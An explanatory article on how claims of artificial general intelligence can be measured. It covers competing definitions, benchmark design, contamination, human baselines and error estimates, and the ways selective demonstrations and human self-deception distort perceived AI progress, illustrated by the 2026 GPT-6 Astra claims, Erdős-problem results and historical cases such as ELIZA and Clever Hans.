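# Measurable tests for claims of artificial general intelligence

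## What does it mean to measure progress toward general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that would match people across most or all cognitive tasks, unlike a program that does one job, such as playing chess. Researchers have pursued the idea under various names since the 1950s, and several large technology companies now state it as their goal. They have never agreed on how to recognise success. No empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject.

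The lack of a test matters most when someone claims to have reached AGI. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed it had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". In his post, reproduced in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, he gave the number of Nvidia chips behind the model but no test result. The AGI Society notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. That makes the claims hard to check, because what counts as evidence depends on what each man meant by AGI.

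### Definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, while writing about automated military production. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes his definition. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that could serve in "essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". A tester could apply the last clause by putting a system into one role after another and counting the roles it could not fill. "Essentially" allows some failures, but the definition does not specify how many. The comparison with the brain concerns how the machine is built as much as what it accomplishes, and no exam score measures its complexity.

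In 2001 Shane Legg, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, coined the same term without knowing of Gubrud's, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book he and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. The book describes systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, solve varied problems in varied contexts, and can learn to handle problems unknown to them when they were built. Testing for that requires problems newer than the system, drawn from several fields, and a record of whether it gets better at them. The definition includes no comparison with people, so a system could meet it while doing worse than most adults. Goertzel seems content with that, since he calls the human level "an arbitrary point" in an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

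OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into breadth, across different kinds of work, and autonomy, meaning that no person directs each step. A test would need a list of the kinds of paid work, the value of each, the output of human workers at each, and a count of how often a person had to step in. The result could change depending on whether "most" refers to occupations, tasks or wages.

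*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, a commentator's essay in Notes from the Circus, points out a further difficulty: the value of work changes with demand, so a machine could cross the line, or drop back below it, because prices changed, even if the machine itself stayed the same. The essay also mentions a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft which, according to documents that The Information reported on, treated AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check that figure but would learn very little from it about the systems' cognition.

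François Chollet, who devised the ARC series of puzzle tests, argued in 2019 for putting more weight on how efficiently a system acquires a new skill than on what it can already do. On this view, a program with a million memorised solutions may be less intelligent than one that needs two examples to learn a task. Testers therefore have to record the final score and how many examples, actions or hours the system and a person each used on an unfamiliar task. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer whom Musser interviewed, applies a similar standard to current systems. He says a truly intelligent machine would be far more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn better.

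The same machine can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not another, partly because they mix breadth with level of ability. Musser separates the two by contrasting a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs that learn to predict text), which were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models did things that nobody had directly trained them to do. They have a fair case under Goertzel and Pennachin's wording, at least on breadth, but almost no case under OpenAI's, since the chatbots of 2023 did not outperform people at most paid work. A test result cannot resolve that dispute unless the two sides agree on a definition.

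Some critics think that measuring progress toward general intelligence rests on a mistake. Notes from the Circus cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test", and argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in quantities, with equal steps along a single line. Much of this seems right, but it doesn't rule out every kind of measurement. Burnell and colleagues propose to report, for each of ten mental faculties, the percentage of a human sample that a system outperforms. That only requires ranking people and systems on each faculty, without assuming equal steps or a single line. A statement such as "60% of the way to AGI" does require equal steps, and so far it has no basis.

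### The parts of a measured result

Suppose a company shows an audience its new system correctly solving three scheduling problems, such as drawing up a hospital's nursing rota. A demonstration like this shows what a system did on occasions its makers chose, without counting its failures. An outside group then writes 100 new problems of the same kind, and the system solves 12.

A system with a 12% success rate can still solve all three problems in a demonstration. If the problems were picked at random, this would happen about once in 580 tries (0.12 × 0.12 × 0.12), so the audience almost certainly did not see a random selection. But a company that had tried 25 problems in private would expect about three successes, and it would show those.

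The outside group's 100 problems form a task set. A benchmark is a task set with a scoring rule, kept fixed so that testers can compare different systems. The tasks in a benchmark limit what its scores can show. A score on 100 nurses' rotas supports a claim about making nurses' rotas. If the group calls the problems a test of "planning", it is also making a claim about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

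The scoring rule has to specify, before anyone runs the system, what counts as a solution and how many attempts are allowed. If the invented system had an independent 12% chance on every attempt at every problem, giving credit for at least one success in ten attempts would raise its expected score from 12% to about 72% (1 − 0.88¹⁰) without any improvement in the system. Allowing ten attempts may be sensible where a wrong answer does no harm and someone can spot the right one, but not for a nurses' rota that goes straight into use.

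The group wrote new problems because the old ones might have been in the system's training data, which researchers call contamination. A held-out test is stricter, because its items stay hidden from developers and out of training data until the system has been scored. Burnell and colleagues want such tests for every faculty they list because, they argue, success on items a system has already seen is unlikely to indicate general intelligence.

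A score of 12 out of 100 is also hard to interpret without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The system is far behind if the median adult solves 70 problems, but if the median adult solves only 5, the problems are hard and the system is ahead. The baseline depends on which group is tested. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine. Professional schedulers would set a higher bar, so anyone who claims that a system matches "humans" should specify which group they mean.

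Scores also depend on the harness, the software that handles a model's memory, tools and instructions during a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, the same Astra model scored 62.7% with a standard harness that discarded its reasoning after every move and 99.9% with one that let it keep that reasoning, Business Standard explains. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They concede that this awkwardly implies a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Since a score reflects both the model and the harness, a report that names only one of them is incomplete.

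The next step is to estimate the error. If a system solves 12 of 100 problems, a standard calculation (the Wilson interval, at 95% confidence) puts its underlying success rate between about 7% and 20%. A rival system that solved 15 might be better, but this result would be weak evidence of that. The interval accounts for luck in which problems came up and in how the system happened to answer them, but not for a badly worded prompt or problems that fail to isolate the ability being tested. Running the whole set several times helps with luck in the answers, since generative systems can give very different results on the same task from one run to the next, especially when the task has many steps.

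Finally, other people must be able to reproduce the result. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, said that OpenAI changed Astra's published hallucination rate (roughly, how often it makes things up) from 4.2% to 2.0% after launch and then changed it back, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. There may be an innocent explanation, but a reader who cannot rerun the test cannot tell whether OpenAI corrected an error or chose the more flattering run. However, if everyone has the test items, they are no longer held out. As a remedy, Burnell and colleagues recommend that an independent third party audit both the tasks and the results.

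### A better score, a more general system, and AGI

People often infer from a system's improvement on one task that it has become more general, and then that it is AGI. Each conclusion needs evidence beyond what supported the previous one.

Improvement on a task is the easiest kind of progress to establish. If next year's version of the scheduling system solves 40 new problems of equal difficulty, under the same rule and in the same harness, that is 28 more than this year's version solved, a gain far larger than chance would explain. OpenAI claims this kind of improvement for Astra. According to its figures, reported by Business Standard, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7%. The time per task fell from 75 minutes to 40. If outsiders obtain similar numbers, that would be good evidence that Astra operates computers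 better, and accepting it would not require a theory of intelligence.

To show that a system has become more general, a tester has to try it on different kinds of task, including kinds its developers did not prepare for, and count losses as well as gains. An average is not enough on its own, because a system that scores 90, 10, 10 and 10 in four fields has the same mean as one that scores 30 in all four, though the second is much more even. Astra's record was mixed. Live Science reports that its ARC-AGI-3 result was far ahead of earlier models, but its score on an aggregate index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis was 61, the same as its predecessor's, and it did worse on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. These results are evidence against a broad advance, but they are not decisive, because an index covers only the fields its compilers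 chose and a system might have improved in others.

Anyone claiming AGI needs to define it and set a threshold before seeing the results, then test everything in the definition. Burnell and colleagues propose profiles that compare a system with a sample of people on ten faculties, and these show how demanding such testing is. The researchers say a system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median in all ten matches at least half the sample. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile in all ten, they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no sample captures the full range of human ability.

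All the evidence must also come from one system, because a company could have ten systems that together do everything a person can without having one that does it all. Around the time of the September claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a different, more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra formalised and verified it, so only the formalisation and verification count as evidence about Astra.

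The same requirements apply to people who deny that AGI has arrived. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He may be right, but "creative spark" currently has no task set or scoring rule, so a denial that relies on it is no easier to check than Huang's claim.

It is possible to measure progress without testing for AGI at all. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare models by how well they predict text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Log-perplexity is the average, over N pieces, of the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the piece that actually came next:

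L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A lower score is better, and perfect prediction scores zero. OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its recent models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The article also reports objections from Google DeepMind researchers, who said that a low score does not prove accuracy, and from Microsoft's AI chief, who said that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable.

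The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the proposal but noted that it covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and leaves out the later training that turns the model into a usable system. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph, despite almost three years of development between them. The scale also has no mark for AGI. Thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

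## Why are demonstrations not enough?

Companies usually announce a new ability by demonstrating it in a video, a live session or a list of problems their system has solved. Because they choose what to show, a poor system can look much like an excellent one, even if nothing is faked.

### What a demonstration leaves out

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a six-minute video in which Gemini appeared to watch a person draw pictures, shuffle cups and make hand signs, and to comment aloud. Google's staff had actually given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts, then presented the results as a spoken conversation. A note below the video disclosed that Google had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but it didn't mention the still frames. In one scene the model seems to work out from a few gestures that the person is playing rock, paper, scissors.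 According to the prompts Google published in a separate post for developers, the model received pictures of all three gestures together, with a hint that they belonged to a game. A person had therefore already picked out the informative moments, which is a large part of watching a video.

Makers can also choose tasks that suit their system. On 7 January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and the researchers had chosen sentences that needed only those words and rules. The translations were real, but they were poor evidence of how the program would handle a Russian text that someone else had chosen.

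Demonstrations can be selective without anyone being dishonest. In 1987 the US National Bureau of Standards helped run live tests of speech recognisers, in which visiting speakers talked into a microphone at each laboratory. Pallett reports in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* that error rates for these visitors were about the same as for recorded speakers, but higher than for some of the very experienced speakers whom laboratories used in their demonstrations. Those speakers had presumably learned how to talk to the recognisers through practice.

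Demonstrations can easily leave out failures, which stay hidden unless someone reports them. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its then-unreleased Astra model had produced results on ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it had tried, how much human guidance the model received, or what the failed attempts cost. The mathematician Terence Tao has the same complaint about most of the public evidence on AI in his field, and his *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) adds that readers often can't tell how much of a solution was already in print.

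A short calculation shows how much the number of attempts matters. Suppose a system succeeds one time in ten, independently on each attempt, and its makers want a film of five tasks without a single mistake. If they allow k takes per task and keep a successful one wherever they get it, their chance of a flawless film is

(1 − 0.9ᵏ)⁵

A system that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing five such tasks on film with one take each. With 44 takes per task, its chance rises to about 95%, and filming takes less than four hours at a minute per take. A system that succeeds 99% of the time also has about a 95% chance of completing all five, with only one take each. A viewer who doesn't know the number of takes therefore can't tell from the film which system made it. If an outsider had set the five tasks and allowed one attempt at each, the same five successes would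 be about 95,000 times as likely from the better system as from the worse one.

Real systems don't fail as independently as this. They tend to succeed at some tasks nearly every time and at others never, so extra takes help less than the formula implies. Makers who want a film with no failures therefore have to choose the tasks as well.

### How speech research came to require scores

Speech and language researchers ran into this problem decades ago. By 1964 the US agencies that paid for machine translation had begun to doubt it, and the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, to advise them. In its 1966 report, the committee concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. It also invited readers to compare recent machine output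 with samples from the 1954 demonstration, and observed that the older samples read better. This was because the sentences in the demonstration had been picked for the system, while the newer systems were translating ordinary scientific text. American funders withdrew most of their support as a result.

In 1969 Pierce turned to speech recognition in a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America titled "Whither Speech Recognition?". He compared the field's attraction to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and suggested that people used glamour and deceit to raise money for it. He also complained that researchers rarely ran experiments from which anyone could learn something definite. Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition work for some years. The Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, paid for a five-year speech programme from 1971 but then let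 it lapse.

Other parts of AI were still well funded in the late 1970s. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) describes how researchers kept the money coming by promising more in each proposal than in the last, and how everyone declared the earlier problems solved at the end of each round. In the 1980s, Kenneth Church wanted to work on labelling each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. Colleagues told him that the field had already solved this, along with the rest of syntax, and that he should try something harder. But the problem had not been solved. By 1988 the AI boom had ended in a bust, and his talk that year on a labelling program that actually worked got a surprisingly warm reception.

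Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted funding for speech and language in the mid-1980s by making evaluation the centre of the programme. Church and Hestness think that no other kind of programme could have won American money at the time. Pallett's notes on the tests of June 1988 give the procedure in detail:

1. Everyone worked from the same data, a collection of recorded sentences with a vocabulary of 991 words. Researchers also agreed on a standard training set of 72 speakers, which excluded everyone whose voice was in the test.
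2. The Bureau of Standards, which was not building a recogniser for the programme, chose the test items. It picked 300 sentences that it had not used in earlier tests, 25 from each of 12 speakers, and kept a further set back for later years.
3. A program counted the errors, so nobody had to judge whether a transcript was good.
4. The laboratories ran their own systems but reported the results through scoring software that the Bureau had written and distributed.

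The measure was word error rate. The scoring program lines up the system's output with the correct transcript at the lowest cost, then counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I) and divides by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If the speaker says "list the ships in port" and the system prints "list ships in the port", it has deleted "the" before "ships" and inserted "the" before "port". That is two errors in five spoken words, an error rate of 40%. Even this simple count required agreement on details such as spelling. One laboratory's system printed "San Diego" as two words where the shared word list had a single entry, so the scorers needed a standard spelling before they could compare its output with that of other systems.

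In 1987, Wayne's programme required laboratories to report results both with a grammar that limited which words could follow which and without one. A laboratory giving a demonstration would have switched the grammar on, so its audience would not have seen how the system performed without it. For the best systems with a grammar, Pallett gives typical figures of 96% of words correct and a total error rate of 6.5%. Without a grammar, the worst results were about 20% of words correct and an error rate above 150%. The rate can exceed 100% because any words the system inserts that nobody said also count as errors.

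A researcher named Hunt simulated the metric's scoring and found that it understated the errors of bad systems. In one case the software reported an insertion rate of 73% when the true rate was 100%. The bias was negligible for good systems. Because everyone used the same published method, Hunt could find the fault and everyone could allow for it.

Later tests used harder material. The lowest error rate was 27% on radio business news in a 1995 pilot and 13.5% on broadcast news in 1998. The recordings differed, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. The testers found no significant difference between IBM's winning entry and the entries just behind it, from groups in France and Cambridge.

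Neither side liked the idea at first. Funders repeated Pierce's jibe that measuring would not turn water into gasoline, and researchers said that constant testing was like being back in first grade. Church and Hestness take their explanation of why it won people over from the linguist Mark Liberman, who called the programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof", answering Pierce's letter almost word for word. Funders no longer had to trust a laboratory's account of itself or know enough phonetics to see through it. They could watch the error rate fall from year to year before deciding whether to continue. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour, because automatic scoring let them see at once whether a change had helped. Some groups joined without funding, just to take part.

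Church and Hestness much prefer evaluation to the old quarrels between schools, but they fear that the field has replaced "content-free debates" with "mindless metrics". Reviewers came to reward better numbers, and papers offered less explanation of why a method worked. Scores can also be too harsh. If the answer key for a picture lists "cap", a system that answers "baseball cap" gets no credit. Scores can be too generous when developers train and test on the same kind of data, as they usually do, while users bring new kinds of data. Jack Godfrey, who worked on such tests, saw a large gap between systems' scores in academic contests and their performance on the tasks that sponsors cared about. Several companies have reported error rates on recorded telephone calls that fall within the range of disagreement between human transcribers. Church and Hestness do not conclude that the machines are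 as good as people, because the machines still make mistakes that no person would.

These are serious faults in the method, and developers who chase a score can make them worse. But outsiders can inspect the method's results, whereas the 1954 translation demonstration gave them nothing comparable to check.

### Erdős problems, announced and tested

Two claims about the same kind of mathematics, made eleven months apart, show the difference. Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of mathematical questions. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved.

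In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems". *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) quotes the post, which Weil has since deleted. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Weil also claimed progress on eleven more problems and that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems, objected at once. He had marked them "open" because he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake.

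Olson's claim that the model had copied answers from the internet and passed them off as its own seems unfair. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who ran the search, describe it in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). For every problem listed as open, they gave GPT-5 a link or a screenshot and told it to look for an existing solution or partial progress. It found published solutions to ten, some of them very hard to find. One was in a brief side comment in a 1961 paper, which relied on an earlier paper in German. They say they saw no case in which the model pretended to have found a correct reference. So GPT-5 did what they asked, and did it well. The false part was the announcement, in which "found solutions" could mean finding either a paper or a proof, and which also omitted the number of problems tried. Bloom's list still had 685 open problems at the end of that month.

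In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a test that used the same source of problems and was intended to supply information that announcements leave out. Bloom, who helped design the test, went through the 652 problems then open and chose the most interesting and difficult, which gave 68 conjectures. To score, a system had to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. Each system had one attempt per conjecture, with no human help or internet access, and limits of $300 and 72 hours. Nobody had solved the problems, so no model could have memorised the answers.

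Five models took the test. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models resolved none. Astra disproved problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proved problem 126 in 16 hours for $247.

Astra had also disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. A press release would have led with that result. But OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when the test ran, so Epoch calculated its costs using an older model's rates. At the actual prices, about twice as high, the solution had cost $405, which was over the limit, so Adamczewski and Bloom removed it from the score. They concede that the correction is imperfect, because Astra had paced its work using a meter that understated its spending.

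They then ran further attempts outside the rules, with larger budgets and different set-ups, and kept these apart from the score. Counting everything, Astra resolved five conjectures at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successes / attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
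| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra made 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures and resolved none. All the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. A company that wanted an impressive demonstration could have published only the five proofs, all of them correct. Readers who also see the failures learn that Astra resolves two of these conjectures reliably, three inconsistently, and so far none of the rest. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes such breakthroughs as "real but still fairly uncommon".

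The choice of problems in the test reflects Bloom's taste, and seven of them concern a single topic. With only 68 problems, the uncertainty is also large. By the standard calculation, 2 out of 68 is compatible with an underlying success rate of about 1% to 10%, and 0 out of 68 with a rate of up to about 5%. The score alone is therefore weak evidence that Astra is better than the other four, though its repeated successes on problems 74 and 126 show that its two results were not luck.

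### What a single success can prove

One verified success is enough to show that a machine can do something at all, however often it fails. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, records that nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument, and that many consider it worthy of a top journal. The result showed that sceptics who thought such a result beyond AI were wrong, regardless of how many other problems the model had failed on. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes results like this one as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. Bloom had objected to the 2025 announcement and to the use of his list as a benchmark, but he and Adamczewski count this solution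 among those that mark a watershed.

This argument seems right, but it depends on how the results are checked. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for the ten results of August 2026, so nobody had to trust the model that the proofs were valid. Mathematicians still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original problem and judge whether the result was important (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Novelty also needed checking. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the problems' main results for at least ten years, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Even valid proofs could therefore be weaker evidence of originality than the announcement implied.

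Whether a demonstration is enough also depends on the claim it is meant to support. One new proof by a machine is enough to refute the claim that no machine can do original mathematics. A claim of AGI requires evidence of how often a system succeeds and across how many kinds of work, which one proof cannot provide.

A further argument for demonstrations is that benchmarks miss abilities that nobody has thought to test. The 2025 literature search began when GPT-5 found the solution to problem 339 on the first query, from a screenshot, which surprised Sawhney and Sellke into trying the rest of the list. A fixed test can also miss an ability because it requires answers in a particular form. The unit-distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean.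 A system that could find such a proof might still score zero on FrontierMath Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that the benchmark's scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason.

Events soon showed that a fixed-budget score can fall far short of what is possible. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) a mathematician recalls that the release shocked even the most adamant sceptics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in that release. The September score was still correct for the models, software and $300 that produced it, but anyone who had read it as a ceiling on AI would have been wrong within two months.

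This time Liu also gives a rough count of attempts, about 4,000 problems, and groups the manuscripts into 372 families of results. If each family settles one problem, the success rate was about 9%, close to that of the one-in-ten system in the calculation above. That figure is provisional, since about half the manuscripts were unverified at release and OpenAI withdrew three of them within days because of a sign error.

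## How do people deceive themselves about AI progress?

Even when a company publishes every attempt and failure, people can honestly misread the record. The company's own researchers may be the first to do so, because they want the system to work. A user who has spent weeks on a theory with a chatbot wants the theory to be true. A critic who has said for years that machines cannot think has something to lose if they start to look as though they can.

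### Names and first steps

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, made fun of mistakes he saw in AI research, including his own. One was naming parts of a program after abilities they had not been shown to have. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has shown nothing about understanding, since the computer would run the same instructions under any name, but may come to believe that the loop understands. McDermott suggested renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it did part of what understanding involves. He thought the General Problem Solver, a program from the 1950s, would have caused much less excitement if it had been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

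The linguist Emily Bender is similarly suspicious of the word "reasoning". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that language models repeatedly output likely next words and that the people testing them interpret this as reasoning. She may be wrong about what the models do, but McDermott's remedy works either way. "Solves 80 of 100 new logic puzzles" is a claim that others can check, and they can argue later about whether to call it reasoning.

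McDermott also described a researcher who writes version I of a program, finds its faults, and explains how version II will fix them. Ireson-Paine's later commentary, which shares McDermott's title *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, summarises the error as acting as though finding the faults were the same as having written version II. The error also slows research, since few people want to work on a problem that looks solved, as Church found in the 1980s. Giving credit only for the version that ran avoids this error.

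People sometimes treat every improvement in a program as progress along a line that ends at human intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, after a remark by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. A rising score can't by itself show that a method will reach its goal, just as getting closer to the moon with every branch doesn't show that the monkey will land there.

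Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, put this first among four fallacies in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Her examples included the chess computer Deep Blue and the language model GPT-3, both of which people had described as steps towards general intelligence. Her other three were:

- **Assuming that what is hard for people is hard for machines.** Computers played world-class chess long before they could match a small child at walking around a cluttered room.
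- **Wishful mnemonics, now in the names of tests.** In 2018 headlines announced that computers read better than people, because two systems had beaten a human score on a "reading comprehension" benchmark. The test only required them to pick out a stretch of the given passage that answered a question.
- **Assuming that intelligence is all in the brain.** Mitchell doubts that anyone can separate it from having a body, emotions and a social life.

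These are good reasons to ask for more evidence, but they don't show that a particular system isn't on the way to general intelligence. A better chess program was better only at chess, whereas language models have improved at translation, programming and mathematics together, so the idea of a continuum is more plausible for them than it was for Deep Blue. The last item on the list is a disputed theory of intelligence rather than a fallacy. A system without a body produced the Erdős proofs, which is evidence against that theory in mathematics.

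### Clever Hans and ELIZA

In the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Hans, that seemed to do arithmetic, tell the time and read German. Hans answered by tapping his hoof. A commission examined him in September 1904 and found no trickery. He often answered correctly for strangers when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out a secret signal.

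The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. In some trials, for example, two people each whispered a number to Hans, so that neither knew the sum. In others, Pfungst used large blinders to block Hans's view. Hans was right about nine times in ten when he could see someone who knew the answer, and no more than about one time in ten otherwise.

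Pfungst watched the questioners closely and found that after asking a question, they leaned forward very slightly to look at the hoof, which prompted Hans to start tapping. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and raised their heads a little, and he stopped. They didn't know they were doing this. Pfungst then took the horse's role, tapping while people thought of a number, and 23 of 25 people gave him the same signal. Hans was unusually good at noticing tiny movements, but his audience had credited him with a different ability.

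The person asking the questions should not know the answers, or should have no way to convey them. People who test chatbots by hand often break this rule. For example, if a user who knows the answer asks "are you sure?" after each wrong reply and stops at the right one, the chatbot can get there just by changing its answer often enough. A script that asks every question once, in words fixed beforehand, removes that help. It would also have removed the hint about a game in Google's Gemini demonstration.

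Users of ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, were misled by their own interpretation of its replies. Bender describes how simple its rules were. Some swapped "I" and "you" and added a stock phrase, so "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?". Others matched a keyword, so "everybody" could produce "Who in particular are you thinking of?". ELIZA needed almost no knowledge of the world because Weizenbaum had it imitate the kind of psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's statements into questions.

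Joseph Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules behind his chatbot ELIZA would realise it understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, and professional psychologists discussed using it to provide therapy more widely. People now call it the ELIZA effect when someone attributes understanding to a program because it produces fluent language. According to Bender, this happens because people interpret any language by working out what someone must have meant by choosing those words, which requires them to imagine a mind behind the text. They do this by reflex, even when a program produced the text.

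An impression of understanding is weak evidence that a system understands, since ELIZA can produce the impression too. It doesn't follow that every system that gives the impression lacks understanding. Bender writes that today's chatbots lead people to imagine "a mind that isn't there", but the ELIZA effect can't establish that the mind is absent, because people would react the same way if there were one. Testers can control for this by setting the impression aside and asking the system questions that ELIZA's method could not answer, such as what follows from two facts mentioned at opposite ends of a long story. Running a simple program like ELIZA on the same questions, without telling the judges which system gave which answers, shows how much of the score could come from fluency alone.

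### Programmers who felt faster

People can also misjudge how AI affects their own work. Becker, Rush and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and published the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years.

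Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any tools or none, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and logged their time. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The researchers estimated the change in time,

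S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without) − 1

and adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. Afterwards, they asked the developers how much AI had helped. They also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result.

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a job that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
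| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time, but it had slowed them down by about that much. Their forecasts for individual jobs correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so their mistake was mainly about the effect of AI. Nobody did the same job both ways, so they had no direct comparison. In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and more of it prompting, waiting, checking output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken that for speed, but this is a guess. Rush told Davison, in *Does AI really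 make coding faster?*, that the study did not fully explain the gap.

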